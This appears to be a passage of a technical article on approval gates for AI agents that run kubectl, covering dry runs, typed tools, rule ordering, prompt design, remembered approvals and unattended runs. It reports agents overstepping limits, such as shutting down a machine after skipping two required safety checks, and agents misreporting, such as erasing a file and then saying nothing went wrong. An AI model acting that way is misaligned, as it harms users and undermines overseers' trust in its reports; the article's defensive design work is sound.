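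A capable model still has to judge the observations. When a weaker model was the approver, giving it the report cut the share of twins it blocked from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but the harm rate rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

The 1.0 percent figure also makes Caper look slightly better than it is, because it counts only blocks of the command that starts the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks (52.5 percent). Only 102 of the 204 are dangerous, so at least five twins had a command blocked, though some of those blocks may have been justified. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 79 percent of the tasks. The agent completed fewer tasks safely than it did with no approval, but the agent also refused or paused more often before doing harm.

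Wu and colleagues ran each task once per system, and no attacker in either set tried to deceive Caper. A program can behave differently on its next run or delay its effect. Caper also can't roll back anything that leaves the container, so it turns the network off.

### Dry run and kubectl diff

Because of that network restriction, Caper's method can't be used unchanged for Kubernetes. Even `kubectl get pods` fails without network access, but allowing access would let a restart command affect the real cluster. The method would still work for `check-health.sh` if the gate could answer the script's requests from a test cluster. For changes to the cluster itself, the API server supports trial runs through its server-side dry run feature.

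Suppose Alice's agent now proposes to raise the checkout service's memory limit from 256 to 512 MiB and has written the new settings to `checkout.yaml`. Before showing her a prompt, the gate runs `kubectl diff -f checkout.yaml`. Kubernetes' *KEP-491*, the design document for the command, and Kubernetes' description of its API together give these steps:

1. kubectl fetches the Deployment as it is now, including its resource version, an identifier that changes with every update.
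2. It sends the change to the API server as a dry run and includes the resource version, so that the comparison doesn't pick up somebody else's edit.
3. The API server checks that the user may make the real change. It then merges the change into the Deployment, fills in default values, runs admission control and validates the result.
4. It stops before storage and returns the Deployment that it would have stored.
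5. kubectl saves the old and new versions as files and compares them line by line.

The result, shortened, might look like this:

```
     resources:
       limits:
-        memory: 256Mi
+        memory: 512Mi
       requests:
-        memory: 256Mi
+        memory: 512Mi
```

The file changed only the memory limit. In this invented example, the second change comes from a webhook, a program outside the API server that admission control calls. Alice's company uses it to keep the reserved memory equal to the limit. Neither a static filter nor a classifier could have found that change in the command or the file. According to the Kubernetes documentation, however, fields set by admission control can have different values in the real request.

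`kubectl apply --dry-run=server` returns the resulting object without comparing it to the old one, and Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) notes that this makes changes hard to find in a large object. The `--dry-run=client` flag only prints what kubectl would send, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), so it would show Alice the new limit but not the webhook's change.

A dry run can also show how many objects a deletion would affect. With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl delete pods -l app=checkout` lists the pods it would delete and leaves them running.

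A dry run needs the same permission as the real change, so if the agent's account is read-only, the gate needs write credentials to produce the preview. Some webhooks have side effects and don't support dry runs. If a change would call one, the API server rejects the dry run even though the real change might succeed, so a failed preview should lead to a prompt rather than a refusal. The Deployment can also change while Alice is reading the preview. If the real request includes the resource version from the preview, the API server rejects it with a conflict error when someone else has edited the object, and the gate can show her a new comparison.

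### What the preview can't show

A dry run misses most of a command's visible effects because it stops before the API server stores anything. Controllers, the control plane programs that act on stored objects, start replacing pods only after the API server has stored a Deployment. Knative, a project for running applications on Kubernetes, tells its users that during a dry run controllers don't react, no pods start, and nothing contacts external systems. Alice's new limit could pass every check on a cluster where no node has 512 MiB free, and the new pods would then wait for space. A dry run also wouldn't show that the new version of the shop crashes on startup.

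Dry runs show even less about deletions, because much of a deletion's effect comes later. A dry run of `kubectl delete namespace shop` confirms only that the API server would accept the deletion of the namespace itself. Controllers remove its contents afterwards. Similarly, the preview for deleting the storage claim `orders-db` doesn't include the volume's reclaim policy. A gate therefore has to list the namespace's contents and look up the reclaim policy separately. Claude Code does something similar on a smaller scale. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` itself and gives the classifier the result.

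A dry run can't preview the effects of a program run through `kubectl exec`. The program can empty a database inside a container without changing any object that the API server stores, so the server has no write to simulate. A dry run also doesn't cover traffic through `port-forward`, files that `cp` overwrites on Alice's laptop, or changes to her kubeconfig. When changing an object has effects outside the cluster, such as a controller ordering a load balancer from a cloud provider, the dry run shows only the object.

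### Cost, delay and coverage

Wu and colleagues timed the same approver model with and without a report of the command's effects in a sandbox. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 without it. The slowest 5 percent of decisions took more than 6.4 seconds with the report and more than 11.4 without it, so the report may have shortened the model's reasoning in some cases. Running the command in the sandbox added about half a second if the approver allowed the command and 1.5 seconds if it didn't. Model calls for a whole task, including the agent's own, cost 1.9 cents with the report and 1.7 without.

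| | Classifier that reads text | Caper | Server-side dry run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per command | At least one model call | One model call and a snapshot | A few API requests, no model call |
| Added delay | About 3 seconds in Wu and colleagues' test | About 4 seconds | The time of those requests |
| Commands covered | All, as far as the text reveals their effects | Shell commands whose effects stay in the container | Changes to objects in the Kubernetes API |
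| Compares the change with the user's request | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main gap | Scripts, files and the state of the cluster | Anything sent over the network | Everything that happens after storage |

A dry run shows what a command would change, but someone or something still has to decide whether Alice wants 512 MiB. Caper's results suggest giving the classifier the output of `kubectl diff` along with the command. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harm on YoloFS-Ext rose from 7.8 to 13.7 percent. All of the increase came from tasks where the tool overwrote a file instead of deleting it. Editing a Deployment is also an overwrite, though nobody has shown that the result holds for kubectl.

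A sensible gate starts with the static filter, which settles most read-only commands. For changes to stored objects, the gate then does a dry run, and the classifier evaluates the command together with the result. On a test cluster, the classifier's approval could reasonably replace Alice's. On production, a miss rate anywhere between 9 and 30 percent is too high for that, so the classifier should only add a warning to the prompt she already gets. For `exec` and scripts that access the cluster, she has neither preview, and the gate should note this in the prompt.

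## Approval rules for named tools instead of command lines

Filters, self-labels and classifiers all have to work out what a command line does, because the model can write anything in it. A builder can avoid much of that work by giving the model typed tools instead. Each typed tool performs one kind of operation and takes arguments with fixed names and types, and the approval rule applies to the tool's name. Here is the same deletion in both designs (the names are invented):

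```
General tool:
  run_kubectl(command = "kubectl delete pod checkout-1 -n shop")

Typed tool:
  delete_resource(kind = "Pod", name = "checkout-1", namespace = "shop")
```

The gate has to find `delete` in the general tool's command string, which might also contain pipes, flags or a second command, but for the typed tool it only has to look up `delete_resource` in a list. The typed tool's code turns the arguments into an API request, so if that code is sound, the tool can only delete, whatever arguments the model supplies.

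### kagent's approval list

In kagent, an agent is an object stored in the cluster, much like a Deployment, and its author writes it as a YAML file. Two lists in the file matter for approval. `toolNames` contains the tools the agent may call, and `requireApproval` contains those that wait for a person. Shortened to two tools, they look like this:

```
toolNames:
  - k8s_get_pod_logs
  - k8s_delete_resource
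requireApproval:
  - k8s_delete_resource
```

The agent in kagent's tutorial has eight Kubernetes tools. Five run without approval. They list resources, describe one, fetch a pod's logs, show events, and export an object as YAML. The other three, `k8s_apply_manifest`, `k8s_patch_resource` and `k8s_delete_resource`, wait for approval while the web interface shows the person the tool's name and arguments. For `k8s_apply_manifest`, the arguments include the complete manifest, the file that describes the object to create or update. If the person rejects a call, the model receives any reason they typed and continues the conversation.

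In the tutorial's example, a user asks the agent to delete a ConfigMap, an object that stores settings, and then rejects the deletion because they want to keep it for now. The model acknowledges this and leaves the ConfigMap alone. A less capable model might propose the deletion again, but that call would also pause for approval.

According to the kagent blog, the cluster rejects an agent definition if `requireApproval` names a tool that is missing from `toolNames`. A misspelt entry therefore causes an error when the author creates the agent, instead of leaving the intended tool without a gate. The check won't catch a deletion tool that the author forgot to mark for approval. A team could catch this with its own check that every tool is listed as either running without approval or requiring it.

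`k8s_get_resource_yaml`, one of the five tools that run without approval, may belong on the approval list too, because it would export the values in a Secret unless the tool's code or the agent's permissions exclude Secrets.

### Azure SRE Agent's rule order

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing faults in cloud systems. Its design is partway between typed tools and a command line. It has one tool for kubectl commands that read and another for those that write, but both take a command line. A rule can name a tool alone or add a pattern that the command must match. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the agent checks each call against the rules in this order and stops at the first match:

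1. **Deny:** the agent blocks the call.
2. **Allow:** the call runs at once.
3. **Ask:** the agent pauses for approval in Review mode, but runs the call in Autonomous mode.
4. **No match:** the tool's default applies.

Only administrators can write deny and ask rules, which cover every conversation. Allow rules can also cover a single custom agent or a single conversation, and any user can add one to a conversation.

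Microsoft's sample policy allows `kubectl get`, requires approval for `kubectl apply` and denies `kubectl delete`. Suppose Alice's agent uses the tool for writes to propose `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml`, which would raise the memory limit. The deny rule covers only deletions and the allow rule covers only the reading tool, so neither matches. The ask rule matches, and Review mode pauses the call. If a colleague had already allowed this exact command in the conversation, the agent would have matched the allow rule before reaching the ask rule and applied the file without asking.

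| Call | Rule that decides | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n shop` | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| `kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml` | Ask | Asks | Runs |
| The same, with an allow rule in the conversation | Allow | Runs | Runs |
| `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout` | None | Asks | Runs |
| `kubectl delete pod checkout-1` | Deny | Blocks | Blocks |

An allow rule overrides an ask rule so that users can skip the prompt for a tool they have already checked. If ask rules took priority, an allow rule in one conversation could never override an administrator's ask rule. But a broad allow rule also overrides a narrow ask rule, so an administrator who allows the whole kubectl write tool and adds an ask rule for `kubectl apply` gets no prompts for `apply`.

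Only a hook can force an approval prompt that no allow rule can remove. A hook is a script or model that evaluates the call before the agent checks any rules. If a hook returns "ask", a person has to approve the call even in Autonomous mode. A hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny. Only administrators can create hooks, and the agent logs every override.

The two modes can also make an ask rule look stronger than it is. Microsoft's *Run Modes* lists Review as the default for new agents but Autonomous as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks. It also recommends Review for production incidents, which requires changing the default. Until someone changes it, an ask rule for `kubectl apply` has no effect during an incident, although the deny rule for deletions still works.

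Only administrators can click Approve in Review mode, but any user can add an allow rule to a conversation. A user who isn't permitted to approve a command might therefore be able to add a rule that lets it run without approval. Another permission may prevent this, which an administrator can check by testing with an ordinary account.

### Hints from the tool server

In kagent and Azure SRE Agent, someone on the operator's side decides which tools need approval. Under MCP, the server that offers a tool can classify it using annotations. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, describes four of them. One, `readOnlyHint`, states whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified, and a client might use it to skip the confirmation prompt. `readOnlyHint` defaults to false and `destructiveHint` defaults to true, so a client that follows the defaults treats an unmarked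 tool as destructive. According to the post, clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

The server's developer writes the hint before any conversation starts, so unlike a self-label, it can't change because of a hostile log line or because Alice complained about too many prompts. But the developer may have made a mistake or deliberately marked a tool that deletes files as read-only. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

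Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The client can't use it to skip a prompt, because that is only safe if the hint is true. But it can act on a hint that a tool is destructive, whoever wrote it, since the worst result is a needless prompt.

Most clients trust any server the user has installed. That is a weak basis for skipping prompts, partly because the specification allows a server's list of tools to change. A server whose tools were all read-only when Alice installed it may offer a deletion tool a month later. A builder can reduce this risk by storing the reviewed tool definitions and asking for a new review when they change.

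### A read-only rule that the platform enforces

Google Cloud uses the same kind of classification, but the platform acts on it instead of the client. Its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system decides who may do what in a Google Cloud project. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* shows a deny policy that blocks a tool call when this condition is true:

```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
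```

The expression checks whether the tool is marked as read-only. If the mark is missing, the expression uses the `false` inside the brackets, so the policy blocks unmarked tools as well as those that write. A blocked call fails with an HTTP error. An administrator can apply the policy to a project, a folder of projects or the organisation.

Somebody still has to classify each tool correctly, and a wrong mark would let a change through here too. But while a badly written client can ignore `readOnlyHint`, it can't skip a check that runs on Google's servers. The policy works only for Google Cloud's own MCP servers, where one company both offers the tools and enforces the rule, so it doesn't help Alice with a server she found on the internet.

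The policy also has no "ask" outcome. If Alice's agent used a tool covered by this policy to restart the checkout service, the call would fail and she would never see a prompt. That suits an agent that should only diagnose faults, but an agent that makes repairs with her approval needs a gate as well. The four designs compare as follows:

| | Who classifies the tool | Who acts on the classification | What happens to an unclassified tool |
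|---|---|---|---|
| kagent's approval list | The agent's author | kagent | It runs |
| Azure SRE Agent's rules | Administrators; users can add allow rules | The agent's platform | Depends on the tool and the run mode |
| MCP's read-only hint | The server's developer | Each client, if its developer chose to | It counts as changing something, though clients vary |
| Google Cloud's deny policy | Google Cloud, for its own tools | IAM | The call fails |

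### What a tool's name leaves out

Looking up a tool by name avoids most of the ways a static filter can misread a command. The result doesn't depend on where the model puts a flag or how many commands it chains, and a security reviewer can read the whole policy in a minute. But the name identifies only the operation, so in kagent's example, deleting a test pod and deleting a production namespace both call `k8s_delete_resource` and produce the same kind of prompt.

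Mehta (2026), an engineering manager at Microsoft, reports the same problem there in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. His team's production rule lets reads run, makes writes wait for approval and blocks deletions. Mehta calls this safe but says that "it treats every change alike". He argues that the risk also depends on the target and on the evidence for the action. In one case, the agent was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar shutdown had been safe before. The agent was authorised to perform this operation, and the operation's name did not show that two checks were missing.

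The target is the easier of the two to add. With typed arguments, a gate can read the namespace and the kind of object directly, without parsing a command:

```
if tool == "delete_resource":
    if kind == "Pod" and namespace == "test":
        return RUN
    return ASK
```

kagent's approval list contains only names, so it can't express this rule. An author could get a similar effect with separate tools for deleting pods and namespaces, or with two agents, one for the test cluster and one for production, each with its own list. This works less well for `k8s_apply_manifest`, because a manifest can describe almost any object. The same tool can change a setting or give an account new permissions, and a gate would have to read the manifest to tell them apart.

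Typed tools also cover only the operations that someone has built a tool for. The tutorial's agent has no tool for restarting a Deployment. A capable model could get the same result with `k8s_patch_resource`, by writing the current time into the pod template as `kubectl rollout restart` does. The gate would still require approval, but Alice would see an edit to a timestamp instead of the word "restart", which makes the approval request harder to judge. A dedicated restart tool would fix this, but someone has to write and maintain it, and every added tool lengthens the list that the program sends to the model.

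Adding one general tool that runs any kubectl command is a quick way to cover rare operations, but it brings back the problem of judging command text, because one rule has to cover both `get` and `delete`. If the tool is on the approval list, Alice has to approve every `get` run through it. If it isn't, the model can use it to delete a pod without approval, even though the typed deletion tool requires approval. An MCP annotation doesn't help, since the server declares it once for the whole tool. The maintainers' interest group is considering whether some annotations should be evaluated at runtime instead.

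Azure SRE Agent's two kubectl tools only partly solve the problem, because something must still keep changes out of the reading tool. The patterns in its rules also match text, so they can have the same gaps as a static filter. If the pattern `kubectl delete *` misses a deletion because the namespace comes before the subcommand, the default applies. In Review mode, the agent would then ask for approval to run a command that the administrator meant to block, and in Autonomous mode it would run the command without asking. Denying the whole write tool by name avoids that gap but also blocks every other change.

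A mixed design seems best for most teams, with typed tools for common operations and a general tool that always requires approval. Suppose Alice's agent makes 100 calls a week, of which 94 are harmless and 6 change something. Typed tools cover 90 of the harmless calls and 5 of the changes, and the other 5 calls go through the general tool. If only the typed reading tools run without approval, she gets 10 prompts, 4 of them needless, and approves every change, as long as the reading tools really only read. These invented numbers assume that the model chooses a typed tool whenever one fits. If it sends half of the 90 harmless calls through the general tool instead, she gets 49 needless prompts. She would see this in the log within a week, and could then add a static filter that lets plain `get` commands through the general tool without a prompt.

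## The approval prompt, the person who answers it, and runs with nobody present

Filters, classifiers and lists of tools determine how often a gate prompts for approval. The value of each prompt depends on what it shows, how carefully somebody reads it, and whether the command that runs is the one they approved. The gate also needs a rule for when nobody is there to answer.

### What the prompt has to show

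HolmesGPT prompts the user when a command isn't on its allowlist. In the example from Holmes, the prompt shows `kubectl scale deployment nginx --replicas=3`, with a one-line description in plain English underneath, and offers three answers:

1. Run the command once.
2. Run it, and stop asking about commands that begin with `kubectl scale deployment nginx`.
3. Don't run it, and tell the agent what to do instead.

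Alice can't tell from the command what it will do. It doesn't specify a cluster or namespace, and it gives only the new number of replicas. It will add one pod if nginx has 2 now, but remove 27 if nginx has 30.

A more useful prompt might look like this (the details are invented):

```
Cluster          production, namespace shop, as user alice
Change           nginx replicas: 30 -> 3
Affects          1 Deployment, 30 running pods
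To undo          scale back to 30
Command          kubectl scale deployment nginx --replicas=3
Requested by     alice, 14:02: "Why is the site slow?"
Model's reason   "nginx is holding too many connections"
```

Alice can now see within seconds that something is wrong, because removing most of the pods is unlikely to speed up a slow site.

The gate can fill in every line except the last without the model's help. It reads the cluster, namespace and user from the kubeconfig file, looks up the current replica count, and gets the change from a server-side dry run. Before running the command, it should add the context and namespace as flags. Otherwise kubectl looks them up again and may find different ones.

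*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a similar prompt for agents on Kubernetes, showing the requester, the rationale, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff. Nobody has measured this design yet. Showing the requester matters most when one person approves what somebody else started. In the paper's example, an automatic alert leads the agent to propose a restart, and an on-call engineer who didn't request anything has to decide whether to approve it.

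The line on undoing the change follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The practitioners cared about whether they could recover from an action as well as its type. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether a rollback is possible, and that actions that are hard to reverse should get a stronger warning or a second confirmation.

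Each line added to the prompt is another that the person may skip. In the survey, 31.8 percent of respondents said they check the file that a request names, and 25.2 percent said they focus on the command or title. This is a reason to put the cluster and the change at the top, where a person who reads only one line will probably look. On a test cluster, the gate could hide the rest until Alice asks for it.

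### Why the model's summary can't replace the command

A summary is often easier to read than the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wanted to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a command that checked whether the file existed, edited it in place with `sed -i`, and then searched it for both the old and the new word. The summary "Replace hello with replaced in foo" would be far clearer, and a builder might be tempted to show only the summary.

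A summary written by the model describes the command the model meant to write. If the model confuses `rollout undo` with `rollout history`, its summary will probably mention listing revisions, and the reviewer will approve a rollback without realizing it. The reviewer can notice the mistake only by seeing the command itself. A summary can also be persuasive. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its approval classifier for this reason, and a tired person could be persuaded just as easily.

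Agents' accounts of what they have just done are unreliable too. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. In 68 percent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately wrote that no problems had occurred. The same kind of model writes approval prompts, though it writes them before any damage is done.

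When a command runs a script, such as `python3 setup.py` in one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the approver can't judge it from the exact command alone. The gate should also show the script, or at least state that it couldn't determine the command's effects.

The model's reason still belongs in the prompt, below the command and labelled as the model's. It helps Alice most when it doesn't match what the command does. If the reason mentions listing revisions but the diff changes the Deployment's image, seeing both warns her better than seeing either alone.

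### What "don't ask again" covers

The second answer in HolmesGPT's prompt creates a remembered approval, a yes that also covers later commands matching a stored pattern. Here the pattern is the prefix `kubectl scale deployment nginx`. Alice approved three replicas, but the prefix covers anything that follows it:

| Later command | Runs without asking? | Difference from what Alice approved |
|---|---|---|
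| `kubectl scale deployment nginx --replicas=5` | Yes | Two more pods |
| `kubectl scale deployment nginx --replicas=0` | Yes | Stops every pod |
| `kubectl scale deployment nginx --replicas=3 -n payments` | Yes | Another team's namespace |
| The original command, after a switch to the production context | Yes | Another cluster |
| `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=3` | No | Another Deployment |
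| `kubectl scale deployment/nginx --replicas=3` | No | None, only the spelling |

The stored approval lets a command that causes an outage run without a prompt, but the tool still prompts her when an approved command is harmlessly reworded. The approval also doesn't record which cluster it was given for, so one she gave while experimenting on the test cluster applies to production too.

HolmesGPT keeps the prefix across sessions, in a file called `bash_approved_prefixes.yaml` in the user's home directory. No expiry date is mentioned, so the approval presumably lasts until somebody edits the file, and Alice may have forgotten it by then. The agent's own commands shouldn't be able to write to that file, because adding a line has the same effect as Alice approving a prefix.

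Other tools suggest different patterns. For kubectl, freeact, an agent from Gradion AI, suggests the command and subcommand, so here it would suggest `kubectl scale *`, which covers every Deployment. In Zhong and colleagues' example, the user was looking at a one-word change, and the Codex prompt included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would also cover in-place edits to other files.

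Snowflake's approvals for database statements are much narrower. Each approval covers only the exact statement the user saw, so changing its arguments or target triggers another prompt. Even after the user chooses "Always allow", calls to a stored procedure (a program kept inside the database) can trigger another prompt because the agent can't always determine what the procedure does. A Kubernetes gate has the same problem with scripts. If it saves an approval for `./check-health.sh`, it should also record the script's contents and prompt again when they change.

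Approvals can also expire sooner. freeact separates rules that it saves in a file from rules that last only until the session ends. Warp's *Using the agent*, the documentation for a coding agent, describes an auto-approve setting that covers everything the agent does, but only in one conversation. New conversations normally start with the setting off, so if Alice turns it on in January, it shouldn't approve commands in a conversation she starts in March.

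Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" clicks only widen what an agent may do, and that the products they examined have no systematic way to narrow it again. Automatic suggestions could make this worse. For example, a tool might offer to skip the prompt for scaling commands after Alice has approved ten of them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Alice may have approved the commands because she was tired or in a hurry.

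A broad, lasting approval is mostly fine for commands that only read, except those that disclose credentials. For commands that make changes, the stored rule should include the cluster, the namespace and limits on the arguments, and it should end with the session. A rule such as "Scale nginx in the test cluster to between 2 and 10 replicas until I log out" would save Alice nearly as many prompts as HolmesGPT's prefix does. Typed tools make such limits easy to enforce.

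### One approval for one call

Even approval of a single command can authorise something else if time passes before the command runs. In Podala Narasimha's design, each approval therefore expires, and the gate stores with it a hash of the tool's name and arguments. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different action.

This protects against a changed command. Much of what can change between the yes and the execution lies outside the command, though:

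| What changes | Example | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| The current context | Alice switches to production in another window | Write the context and namespace into the command |
| A file or script | The agent edits `fix.yaml` after the prompt appears | Run a copy saved when the gate showed the prompt |
| The object | A colleague scales nginx from 30 to 40 | Add `--current-replicas=30`, so that kubectl scales only if the number is still 30 |
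| The set of objects | Three more pods acquire the label that a deletion selects | Delete the pods by the names Alice saw |
| The situation | The fault clears up by itself | Let the approval expire |

When the argument is a plain command line, a hash of the arguments detects none of these changes, because the text stays the same. The hash should also cover the file's contents and the resolved cluster. Checking the object itself just before execution leaves a short gap in which it can still change, but a condition enforced by kubectl or the API server can close that gap.

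An approval should also work only once. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that makes an incident worse by repeatedly restarting a Deployment when the fault is in a downstream database. If each approval covers one restart, someone has to approve the second, and by the third they will probably look for another cause.

Expiry matters less in a terminal, where the command runs a moment after Alice types her answer and there is little time for anything to change. If the request goes to a chat channel and the approved command then waits in a queue, a few minutes seems a sensible limit on the approval. Unanswered requests need a time limit too. A restart that the agent proposed at two in the morning may be pointless by nine, so the gate should prepare a new preview before anyone can approve it.

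In Warp, a user can edit a command before approving it, which is quicker than explaining a small correction to the model. The approval has to cover the edited text, and the program should send the model the command that ran. Otherwise, the model may base its next step on a change that never happened.

A gate also has to verify that a person gave the approval. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a system for company documents that borrows only its structure from Kubernetes. For the system's most serious actions, approval goes through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write, and the person has to authenticate separately. A message on Alice's phone would meet these conditions, but a prompt in a terminal that the agent's commands can control would not. The extra step seems reasonable for deleting a production namespace, but it would soon become annoying for routine restarts.

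Rejections need a defined scope as well. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, saw it continue by other means, and couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. If Alice rejects a restart, she may object only to that command, or she may want nobody to touch the checkout service today. HolmesGPT's third answer lets her explain which, but the explanation is only text for the model. A prompt could also offer "reject all changes to checkout in this session", which the gate could enforce.

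### How carefully people answer

The best-known figure on approval prompts is Anthropic's report that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of them. A later Anthropic post adds that users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. In August 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate at 97 percent. An approval rate alone can't show that nobody reads the prompts, though people often quote these figures as proof of it.

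Suppose Alice's agent proposes 100 commands, 6 of which change something, and she rejects one of the 6. If the gate prompts her for all 100, her approval rate is 99 percent. If it prompts her only for the 6 changes, her rate is 83 percent, although she made the same decision with the same care. A model that rarely proposes anything bad also produces a high approval rate, however attentive the user is. The rate does show how often the gate interrupts people for each command they stop, which is about 33 times at a 97 percent approval rate.

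Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. People evidently do object to some approval prompts. But differences in attention can't explain the whole gap, because a plan invites changes of taste and detail that a single command doesn't.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence, because every tester should have refused the dangerous command and only 13.6 percent did. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by working faster.

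Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the early figure, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command before the prompts had piled up. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not have been enough. Two features of the study probably lowered the rates at which testers caught the command. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Alice would presumably take more care with her own shop. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with auto mode as the default.

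Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The approval rate doesn't count commands that run this way, so it understates how many run without review.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from GitHub. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

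| Cause, as Zhong and colleagues labelled it | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model | 168 |
| The program around the model, including its filters and sandboxes | 218 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – the user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| – the prompt didn't give enough information | 31 |

A report can have several causes, and since the 80 and the 31 add up to 111, at least 6 of the 105 reports involve both. In the 80, reading more carefully couldn't have helped, because the user had switched the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice to sessions with hundreds of prompts. The 31 are the clearest evidence that better prompts would help, because the problem in those reports was what the prompt left out. The study can't give a failure rate, because nobody files a report when a prompt works. It also covers files on people's own machines, and clusters may be different.

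Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners in the summer of 2026. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In answer to another question, 70.1 percent said they pay close attention to permissions, which suggests that some people count skimming as close attention. The answers are self-reported, and the volunteers were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners.

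Encouragingly for a gate like Alice's, 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But if the gate already lets read commands through without approval, nearly every prompt she gets is one of these requests. They may stop standing out when she has little else to compare them with.

Replacing approval prompts with rules that users write in advance may not help. In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either prompting for each action or having a model review it. Participants who could set standing rules chose "ask" for most of them, and people then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

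Anthropic has tried to reduce the number of prompts with a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses commands can reach. Commands that stay within those limits can run without approval. According to *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), this cut prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use, which would leave 8 prompts out of 50. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. It also comes from coding, where much of the work stays in one folder. Almost every kubectl command must reach a cluster outside the sandbox, so a Kubernetes team will probably see a smaller reduction.

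None of these studies compared a bare command with a prompt that also shows the cluster and the change, so the case for richer prompts rests mainly on the 31 reports and on common sense. A team can test its own prompts in a test cluster by occasionally replacing the text of one with an obviously wrong deletion, as Anthropic did with its testers, and making sure that nothing runs whatever the person answers. The team would learn more from ten such prompts per engineer than from a year of approval rates.

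### Runs with nobody present

Teams also run agents from scripts, on schedules and in response to alerts. If such an agent proposes a change that needs approval, the gate can refuse or hold it, which engineers call failing closed, or run it, which they call failing open. The tools offer settings for both:

| Tool and setting | What happens to a command that needs approval |
|---|---|
| HolmesGPT with `--bash-always-deny` | HolmesGPT refuses it |
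| HolmesGPT with `--bash-always-allow` | It runs |
| kubectl-ai with `skipPermissions` on | It runs |
| kubectl-ai with `quiet` on | Google Cloud's README gives no rule |
| Nirmata's nctl ai with `--skip-permission-checks` | It runs, unless it is destructive |
| nctl ai with `--force` as well | It runs, even if it is destructive |
| Snowflake's agent with default approvals | The task stops and waits |

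HolmesGPT's `--bash-always-deny` suits a nightly diagnosis because the agent can still run everything on its allowlist and report what it finds. But the allowlist includes the prefixes that Alice has approved. If the nightly job runs under her account and uses the same file, her earlier approval for scaling nginx lets the job scale it to zero. Unattended runs should therefore have their own configuration with no remembered approvals.

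Nirmata's *Security*, part of the documentation for the command-line assistant nctl ai, distinguishes ordinary changes from destructive ones. By default, nctl ai asks before it writes files, runs commands or applies Kubernetes resources. The flag `--skip-permission-checks` turns off these prompts for automated work, but when nobody is present, nctl ai still blocks destructive operations unless the operator also adds `--force`. An operator who skips the prompts only to keep a script from hanging therefore doesn't accidentally permit deletions.

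The extra flag is a good idea, but it is only as useful as the distinction between ordinary and destructive operations. Nirmata gives deleting resources as its example of a destructive operation, so an operator would have to test whether scaling the checkout service to zero also counts. The flag also covers the whole run. In Nirmata's sample request to delete unused ConfigMaps, the model decides which ones are unused after the operator has already given permission.

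In kubectl-ai, `skipPermissions` turns off confirmation for commands that modify resources, and `quiet` makes the program non-interactive. Both are off by default. Google Cloud's examples use quiet mode to fetch logs, which needs no confirmation. Before relying on quiet mode, an operator should test how it handles a change by asking for a harmless label on an object in a throwaway cluster. Setting `skipPermissions` as a flag on the one command that needs it is also safer than setting it in the configuration file, where it would stay on for later ordinary sessions.

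Failing closed can prolong outages. Suppose an unattended agent proposes ten restarts a month, of which nine would end an outage and one would make things worse. Refusing all ten leaves nine outages running until somebody wakes up. Running all ten is better only if the one bad restart does less harm than the nine good ones prevent. That could well be true of restarts, but it is hardly ever true of deletions, because losing one database does more harm than many nights of slow recovery. A team can therefore allow a few reversible changes by name, with limits on how often they run, and fail closed for everything else.

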